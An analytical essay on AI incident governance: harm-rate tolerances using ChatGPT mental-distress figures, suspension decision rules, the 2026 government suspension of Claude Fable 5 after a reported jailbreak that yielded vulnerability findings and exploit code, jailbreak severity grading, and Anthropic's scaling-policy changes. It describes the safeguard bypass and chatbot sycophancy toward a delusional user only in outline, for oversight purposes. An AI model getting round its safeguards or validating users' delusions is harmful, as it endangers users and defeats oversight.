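The rules also require a firm that doesn't know how many clients an incident affected to estimate the number from comparable periods. The firm counts the duration from the start of the incident if it can establish when that was, so declaring the incident late does not delay the count the way it would under Microsoft's 60-minute criterion.

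Gomez and colleagues also use some vague terms. Their immediate triggers depend on phrases such as "significant uplift", and assessors could easily disagree about whether harm is "substantial" (Level 3) or "severe" (Level 4). These terms need measurable proxies as much as the legal terms do.

#### Treating continuing harm as separate events

A *standing condition* is continuing low-level harm across many users, with no single event that marks its start. An assessor looking for an event might find nothing to assess. Clustering cases helps only if people have already recorded them as incidents, and with this kind of harm they often haven't.

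### A worked case: signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the figures behind one of the ten incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A separate 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues describe the case as about 500,000 weekly users at risk of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but OpenAI's 0.07 percent does not include suicidal thinking.

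*About Chatbot Psychosis* by Raicu notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Based on that figure, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that about 560,000 people a week could be showing signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million could be showing signs of suicidal intent. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

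#### Why case-by-case review misses it

Suppose a reviewer at the company opens one of these conversations. A user believes that aircraft are following him, ChatGPT agrees, and the user later ends up in hospital. The reviewer has to decide whether this would have happened without ChatGPT, which is practically impossible to tell from one case without the user's medical history. The reviewer might refer the conversation to a specialist team, but is unlikely to propose restricting a model used by 800 million people because of one conversation. Another reviewer with a similar conversation would reach the same conclusion, and neither would learn how many similar conversations there were.

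The eight criteria do only slightly better. The case meets the first two, though with low confidence about the cause, and activates no immediate trigger. The assessor can group the cases under the fourth criterion because different companies' chatbots have behaved similarly. The grouped case reaches only Level 3 for severity, even though plaintiffs have blamed chatbots for suicides in lawsuits. The severity scale mainly measures tangible losses and has no category for psychological distress, and the assessor can't combine Level 3 scores from several categories into a higher level.

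The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are. The same chatbot reply may do far more harm to someone who already has psychosis, and sexual images of children are a different crime from sexual images of adults. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity score when an incident affects vulnerable people. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to grade incidents.

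The case escalated because the harm crossed borders, although OpenAI's figures aren't broken down by country. A developer reusing the framework to decide whether to restrict its own model would have no use for the cross-border criteria, but without them it would have found no reason to act on this case.

#### How a tolerance would catch it

Gomez and colleagues propose instead to monitor the rate of harm and set a *tolerance*, a limit on how far the rate may rise before someone has to respond. Developers would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously, whereas OpenAI published a single snapshot. The trigger could then be a sudden jump above the usual rate, a steady rise over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed limit.

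If the usual rate is 0.07 percent, the tolerance might be set, for illustration, at 0.09 percent for two weeks in a row. With 800 million users, the trigger would fire if about 720,000 people a week, 160,000 more than usual, showed signs of psychosis or mania in both weeks. Nobody would have to prove what had happened to any one of them. Staff would look for what had changed. If the rise began just after an update, as the flattery did with GPT-4o in April 2025, they could roll the update back while they investigated.

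A steady rate of 0.07 percent would never exceed a tolerance for *increases*, however long it continued. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore call for agreement on an acceptable baseline. Without agreement, each developer will in effect choose its own. The DORA rules partly address this with a limit of 100,000 clients, which the European Commission aimed mainly at large firms, where a small percentage can still be many people. OpenAI's 0.07 percent is far below 10 percent of users, but it amounts to 560,000 people, more than five times the 100,000 limit.

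The rate could also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI points out that some people in every society have these symptoms, so the rate might change because different people had started using ChatGPT. A developer would do better to set the tolerance on how often the model responds badly in such conversations, since a rollback or a new safeguard can change that. OpenAI already estimates this, and reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut inadequate responses in mental health conversations by 65 percent. But the measure is rough, because clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

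### False alarms and alert fatigue

Rare conditions are hard to monitor because even a good detector will flag mostly unaffected people. OpenAI makes this point with a medical comparison. At its own figure of 0.07 percent, 700 in a million users are affected. A detector that catches 99 percent of affected users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would catch 693 of them. It would also flag 9,993 unaffected users, so about 94 percent of its flags would be wrong.

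This makes a tolerance fragile. If the share of wrong flags rose from 1 percent to 1.07 percent, the detector would flag about 700 more people per million, about the same increase as if the number of people with symptoms had doubled. A small adjustment to the detector could therefore set off the trigger when nothing had changed among users, or hide a real increase. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones for this kind of reason. Running the old and new detectors together for a while would at least show how much of a change came from the measurement.

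If most alerts turn out to be false, staff may dismiss a real one. This problem is known as *alert fatigue*, and O'Brien and colleagues compare it to the boy who cried wolf. The volume of data also wears analysts out, which already causes high turnover in security teams. If alerts restrict the model automatically, false ones take a service away from customers for no reason. International bodies have a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues note that escalating cases in which AI's role is doubtful could reduce confidence in the whole process, while waiting for certainty could allow avoidable harm to spread.

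O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording false alarms and missed incidents and using them to adjust the monitoring. They also recommend grading alerts from gentle to "code red", with a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering outputs and a high threshold for shutdown.

A simple calculation supports the grading but also shows where it could go wrong. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *L* the loss that the response would cause. The response is worth making when *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/*H*. Filtering causes little loss, so it is worth doing on weak evidence. A shutdown causes much more, which normally justifies a higher threshold. But if the harm at stake is a thousand times the loss from a shutdown, the developer should shut the model down at any probability above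 0.1 percent. The threshold for shutdown should therefore be low for the worst threats, unless a milder measure would prevent the same harm.

If a developer strictly followed the calculation and shut down its system at probabilities just above 0.1 percent, about 999 of every 1,000 shutdowns would be false alarms, and customers would leave long before the real one. Each false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. *C* should include this loss of credibility, which is very hard to estimate. A less disruptive interim measure, such as restricting one capability for a few hours while analysts check the alert, avoids much of this harm, provided that it blocks the threat.

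## How strong the evidence must be: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

When a trigger fires, staff rarely know whether the danger is real, and they have to decide whether to leave the model running while they find out. The earlier calculation about false alarms covered only one response to one alert. An investigation can last for weeks, and each day of it may do some harm whether the model is running or suspended.

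### A rule for the days of an investigation

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the harm the model would do each day if it is, and *C* the daily loss from suspending the model. (In the earlier calculation, *L* stood for the loss from responding.) The developer should suspend the model during the investigation if *pL* is greater than *C*.

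Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is $50 million and *C* is $2 million. Leaving the model running costs an expected 0.1 × 50 = $5 million a day. Suspending it costs $2 million, so the developer should suspend it even though there is a 90 percent chance that nothing is wrong. The break-even probability is *C*/*L*, or 4 percent.

Suppose the developer could instead switch on a filter that prevents 80 percent of the harm and costs $0.3 million a day in lost business. A fifth of the harm remains, so the expected daily loss in millions of dollars is 0.3 + 0.2 × 50*p*, or 0.3 + 10*p*. This is less than the $2 million cost of suspension when *p* is below 0.17.

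| Expected daily loss | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | $0.5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Use the filter | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Suspend the model | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The filter raises the probability needed to justify suspension from 4 to 17 percent. The higher threshold is right only if the filter works about as well as the developer thinks. If it stops only half the harm, relying on it costs an expected $2.8 million a day at *p* = 0.1, and suspension is the better choice again. The investigators therefore need to test the filter as well as the hazard.

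They also need to repeat the calculation as results come in. If three days of tests bring *p* down from 0.1 to 0.03, the expected harm falls to $1.5 million a day, and a suspension that made sense on the first day no longer does.

### Unknown probabilities and permanent harm

A model released last week has no established value of *p*, so one investigator might reasonably estimate 1 percent and another 30. They can choose a response without agreeing on *p* if they use the table to compare what each mistake would cost. If the true figure is 1 percent, suspending the model costs $1.6 million a day more than the filter. If it is 30 percent, the filter costs $1.3 million a day more than suspension, and leaving the model alone costs $13 million more. The filter therefore has the smallest extra cost in the worst case. But if *L* were ten times as large, suspension would be the safer choice.

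*L* is no easier to estimate. Showing that a model can do something dangerous doesn't show how much damage attackers would do with it, so *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) calls for risk assessments that include real-world impact. *L* should also include only the harm that a suspension would prevent, which was the subject of much of the dispute over Fable 5. Suspending a model that gives attackers alarming help prevents very little harm if they can get the same help from a competitor's model.

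The rule also treats harm as if it accrued steadily and stopped when the model went offline, but some harm happens all at once and is permanent. Suppose a real hazard has a 0.5 percent chance each day of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is still $50 million a day, so the rule gives the same answer as before. But on most days nothing would happen, and staff might take that as a sign that the hazard wasn't real, even though the chance of the disaster over a two-week investigation would be about 7 percent.

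Permanent harm deserves extra weight in *L* because the disaster, unlike a suspension, can't be reversed. How much extra weight is a value judgement and can't be calculated.

### Who has to prove what

People who agree on the rule can still disagree about whose estimate of *p* to use. It therefore matters who has the *burden of proof*, meaning who has to produce the evidence and loses if there isn't enough. When the evidence is weak, a model stays in service if an authority has to show that it is dangerous, but goes offline if the developer has to show that it is safe.

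The developer usually has the logs, the weights and the staff who know the safeguards best, so it can check a report faster than anyone else. That is a good reason to make it produce evidence. But no developer can prove that its model has no jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes all models as vulnerable in principle. A developer that had to prove otherwise could never return its model to service. It would be more reasonable to ask the developer to show that a particular technique gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which tests can establish.

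The evidence required could also increase with the length of the suspension. A credible report might be enough to suspend a system for a few days. To extend the suspension, the authority would have to give the developer its evidence and say what would end the suspension. Officials could then act early on weak evidence, but couldn't use it to keep a product offline indefinitely. A developer could still delay by repeatedly asking for more evidence, so the initial suspension shouldn't require its agreement.

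The United States had no procedure like this in June 2026, when its government forced a widely used model offline for the first time.

### From release to return, 9 June to 1 July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers screened its inputs and outputs for help with hacking. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

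Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It isn't clear when Amazon first told Anthropic. On Friday, 12 June, after a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) reconstructed the day's events from interviews with people on several sides.

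Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of that Friday. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

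The deadline in the second account would have expired at 2:30 p.m. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026), a programmer, independently recorded when Fable 5 was cut off in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. His script, which sent the model a short message about once a minute, stopped working at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

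On 26 June, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were cleared to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with the new classifier. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

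Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Officials had asked for it to be removed from the market, and Anthropic called the order a recall. But the company was working to restore access from the first evening, so the episode was in practice a suspension.

### The government's reasons

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them.

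Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone with an account could have used one of the best hacking tools in existence. *L* would be enormous, so even a small *p* would justify a suspension before any break-ins occurred.

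A jailbreak can be dangerous even if it works on only some kinds of request. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes this point about jailbreaks aimed at high-risk fields and reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks.

Officials also say they tried something milder first. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, the administration's former "AI czar", claimed on X that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once the company had fixed the problem. In an interview with Fox Business, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Several of the broadcaster's sources said the company had known that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.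 If a developer does dismiss a credible warning, an authority has less reason to trust it with the next decision.

A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused anything and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both accounts could be partly true. When the company said it couldn't fix a flaw that nobody had described to it, officials may have interpreted that as a refusal. But by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had at least some information by then.

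In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest explanation on the record. He heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and he said they didn't need to.

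The government hasn't published that evaluation, and Anthropic says the order contained no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg published the letter containing the order on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals of every country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

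It's also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on this ground. Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence. This allowed Commerce to act without showing its evidence to anyone outside the government.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Commerce could have disclosed the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Publishing the technique could have helped attackers, but officials could have given it to Anthropic in confidence. They could have published the steps and the assessment of other models without much risk.

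### Anthropic's objection

Much of the public record about the technical finding comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose and had recently filed for a stock market listing. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. The government's later verdict on the safeguards is also public mainly through Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to understand why the government acted, but CAISI's reasoning isn't public.

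In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to the evidence and the standard. It said it had received only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which was narrow, meaning that it unlocked a specific behaviour. Anthropic said no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of behaviours, for Fable 5.

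Anthropic's main argument was that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone and one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and perfect resistance is probably impossible at present. Anthropic therefore tries to ensure that any jailbreak either is narrow or takes a great deal of effort to find, and it monitors use of the model to catch those that succeed.

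This is a good argument against recalling a model every time someone finds a narrow jailbreak, but it doesn't show that a narrow jailbreak can never justify a recall. A technique that produced a single working attack on software used in most hospitals would be narrow but extremely serious. Anthropic's later proposal for grading jailbreaks accounts for such cases by letting assessors raise a rating for one sufficiently dangerous output.

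The company's test results give it a stronger argument. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report, and many less capable ones also found them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The bypass was real, but if these results are right, attackers could already do the same things with models that nobody had suspended. Suspension would then be the wrong choice under the rule even at *p* = 1.

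The tests are limited evidence because Anthropic ran them itself and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model. Officials were worried about what else someone could obtain in the same way. Even if a small model can match these outputs, the bypass might have produced something better on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

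On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention exploit code until its account of 30 June. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should block high-risk activities, including writing exploits, so the safeguards failed by the company's own standard, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

### What outside experts made of the finding

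Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who wrote an open letter about the case, considered the jailbreak simple. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that, from what he had seen, no jailbreak had taken place. In his view, the researchers had asked for something that security teams use AI models for every day.

The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, pointed out that the same technique works on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. This is an argument for treating the two models alike, which could mean restricting both or neither. If the ability was too dangerous for the public, the government should have restricted both.

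Other evidence better supports the officials' caution. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Officials therefore had reason to think that determined attackers could bypass the model's safeguards. CNAS took no side on Amazon's finding and described its severity as contested.

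The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers found. Two outside specialists broadly agree with Anthropic, and no official has published a technical reply. The government may have had evidence it couldn't share, but if it knew of an output that weaker models couldn't match, it could have said so without revealing the method.

A short suspension could still have been reasonable. On 12 June officials had a warning from a company they trusted about a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and they couldn't yet know whether Anthropic's reassurances were true. Under the rule, that might have justified a few days offline while CAISI repeated the comparison with other models. Anthropic said it had made a first comparison by that Friday evening, so an independent check presumably didn't need 18 days.

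The order was also badly matched to the danger. As written, it was a partial suspension that let Americans keep using the models, but an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. In practice, it became a full suspension. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the models, which might have slowed the repair.

The withdrawal also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass affected safeguards that keep the public from using abilities Mythos 5's users, who were defending computer systems, already had permission to use. Krell says the National Security Agency had kept using Mythos, despite a wider federal ban on Anthropic's products, because nothing else matched it for finding vulnerabilities. Taking such a tool away from defenders weakens security, and that harm belongs in *C* along with the lost business.

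A milder measure might have been available. Anthropic can adjust how cautious its classifiers are, so it could have blocked more cybersecurity requests for a few days and left the rest of the service running. Nobody has shown publicly whether that would have stopped this bypass.

### Four criteria for grading a jailbreak

The two sides had no shared way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

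- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

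In Anthropic's early draft, the assessor adds up the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the result, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other features.

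Nobody has published an official score for Amazon's finding. The table shows roughly how the finding would score under each side's account of the facts.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models gave the same results | Very high, since it opened up the abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low, but above zero because it worked on several vulnerabilities | High |
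| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high, if the technique was as simple as Moussouris judged | Fairly high, for the same reason |
| Discoverability | Low while Amazon kept it confidential, high once the press had described it | Higher from the start, if six companies had found a way through |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably near the top of the scale |

The technique's simplicity makes it more serious on the last two criteria, although critics of the order cited it as a reason for calm. The two results differ in capability gain. Applying the framework wouldn't have ended the dispute on 12 June, but both sides would have known to try the bypass on hard targets and see whether freely available models could match the results.

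CNAS wants the government to have a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other developers' models. Three of the four criteria CNAS proposes resemble Anthropic's, covering how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting material is and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth, *depth*, is whether the jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Depth could matter a great deal, because an attacker who has to start again after every answer gets much less done.

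Anthropic's baseline changes over time, which the company illustrates with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have scored high, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding whether to suspend one model, since suspension prevents little if attackers have equivalents. But if one company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models drop towards zero, even though attackers have become more dangerous. Somebody would then need to respond to the whole group of models, and a score for one jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone to do that.

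### Grades without deadlines

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations "immediately" once it has confirmed that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. But it sets no time limit for that confirmation, so the severity score alone doesn't determine how quickly it must act. Microsoft's 60-minute criterion has the same gap, because the time runs only from the declaration of an incident. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, which should at least shorten the wait before someone reads a report.

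There is still no final shared standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework is open for comment until 21 December and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

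The Forum's four factors closely resemble Anthropic's, and each is scored from zero to three. A capability gain of three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, which is what officials alleged about Fable 5. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary security practices. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions response times in the framework.

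CNAS comes closer to linking scores to actions. It lists responses ranging from fixing the jailbreak to limiting access to users with a verified identity to cutting off the public, and recommends stronger and faster responses for higher risks. It doesn't set time limits for them either. According to Anthropic's source, officials gave the company 90 minutes on 12 June. The company had its new classifier in place 18 days later.

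## Who may stop a deployed model, and what developers have promised

A deadline does little good if nobody on duty has the authority to meet it. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether software or a person can restrict a model, how many people must agree, and who has authority if the usual decision-makers can't be reached.

### Software, one person or several

Software can act within seconds at any hour, and it applies its rule however much revenue is at stake. It works best for narrow measures that staff can easily reverse. But outsiders can trigger it on purpose. In the story of the hijacked requests, the software cut off almost every customer after 3 percent of responses received bad marks. A prankster with enough accounts could have caused the same outage by marking good answers as bad.

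A developer can limit this problem by requiring a person to confirm or lift each automatic restriction within, say, an hour. It must then decide whether the restriction lapses or continues if nobody responds. Letting it lapse would leave a real emergency at night unanswered, but continuing it would prolong an outage caused by a prank.

When people decide, the result depends heavily on how many of them must agree. Suppose three managers judge each alert independently. Each recognises a real hazard 70 percent of the time and wrongly wants to stop the model in 5 percent of harmless cases. (These figures are invented.)

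| Rule | Real hazards that lead to a stop | Harmless cases that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one manager can stop the model | 97% | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but misses two of every three real hazards. Real managers are also less independent than the table assumes. They see the same data and answer to the same shareholders, so they tend to overlook the same hazards, and a second or third opinion adds less than the figures suggest.

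The rules for stopping and restarting a model can differ. A company could let any one manager suspend the model but require all three to agree before restarting it. In the example, a hazardous model would then return only if all three managers overlooked the hazard, which would happen less than 3 percent of the time.

Someone with the authority to stop the model also has to be available at any hour. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the team leader could shut the model down at 5 a.m. without the chief executive because the written plan allowed it. A plan like this needs a list of successors that ends with someone who is always on shift, and a time limit for each to answer.

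### The andon cord

Toyota gives ordinary workers some authority to stop production. Anyone on its assembly lines who notices a defect can pull the *andon cord*, which lights a signal board and brings a team leader to help. The line stops when the car reaches the end of that worker's section, unless the leader has dealt with the problem by then and a second pull has cancelled the alarm.

The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone that the defect is serious, and a manager can't keep the line running by failing to respond. An AI developer could copy this by letting any analyst start a 30-minute countdown. A restriction would then take effect unless a senior colleague cancelled the countdown and recorded a reason.

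The comparison is weaker for false alarms. Stopping an assembly line delays some cars, but stopping a model cuts off people who are using it, possibly including emergency services. The countdown should therefore trigger something mild, such as switching off one feature, and someone more senior should decide whether to suspend the model fully.

### Safety boards in clinical trials

A cord suits defects that one person can see, but medical researchers have a method for harm that shows up only in the totals. Many large trials have a *data and safety monitoring board*, a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in, while doctors and patients still don't know who is getting the treatment. Before the trial starts, statisticians set a boundary for how bad the results may become. The board can usually only recommend stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides.

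The Women's Health Initiative, a US study, tested combined hormone therapy in a trial of 16,608 women that was planned to last eight and a half years. In 2002, after an average of about five years, its monitoring board recommended stopping because the breast cancer results had crossed the trial's stopping boundary and the overall results showed more harm than benefit. The board could detect this by comparing the treated women with a similar group who had received a placebo. No single case could have shown it, because many women develop breast cancer without taking hormones.

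AI developers seldom have a comparison group after a launch, because nearly everyone gets the new model. They could create one by leaving a random 1 percent of users on the old version for a few months. For a service with 800 million weekly users, that is 8 million people. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07 percent, about 5,600 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and chance would usually change that number by no more than about 150. If the rate among everyone else were 0.09 percent, a board could be confident that the difference was real. Changes in who uses ChatGPT, or in how the detector works, would affect both groups alike.

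A board that meets every few months would be too slow to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak. It would be better suited to persistent problems, which the people on shift are likely to miss.

### Anthropic's withdrawal rule and its replacement

Anthropic once had a written rule for withdrawing a deployed model, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy matched dangerous capabilities to the safeguards that each required. If a model turned out to need safeguards that the company couldn't provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or sending questions on some subjects to a weaker model. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the danger threshold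 until the safeguards were ready.

That rule specified a condition, the decision-makers and the result, but it set no deadline beyond a promise to act promptly. It applied only once Anthropic itself had determined that the model needed the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic had also revised its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully defined the fourth. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. The original promise had also included tests to give warning that a model was approaching that level.

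In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update. Anthropic revised it four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no equivalent of the old withdrawal rule.

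Anthropic's policy covers deployed models mainly through Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether the company believes their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do about deployment. The policy does not name anyone to decide in their absence.

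The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve any report that relies heavily on *marginal risk*. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. The requirement is useful because a company under pressure to keep a product running would find that argument attractive.

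A Risk Report could lead to a withdrawal, but no finding in it requires one. The deadlines in the policy are for documentation. For instance, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. It can keep using the model during that time.

Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. They can raise an alarm, as Toyota's workers can, but nothing stops automatically if managers fail to respond.

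Anthropic (2026) described the new policy as voluntary when announcing it. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore change a condition on the day that condition would have required it to act.

### When Anthropic would still pause

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations in which other companies' conduct affects what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern *highly capable* models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

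| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
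| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first two situations leave a large gap. Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models, and one of them is careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay in this situation, although it is probably the most dangerous one.

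The standard of evidence also favours continuing over delaying. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a significant lead, but the obligation ends as soon as it no longer believes it has one. Because competitors keep their plans secret, clear evidence will be rare and doubts will arise easily. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

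The promise to "delay" deployment also fits a launch better than a model already in use. It could be read to cover suspension, but the appendix doesn't mention taking a model out of service.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in circumstances other than those in which it has promised to. The policy also says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this undertaking, because it could consider a pause and decide against it.

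### Whether the promise should depend on competitors

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to stop even if others don't could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not arisen when it wrote the policy, but says it wanted to prepare for it.

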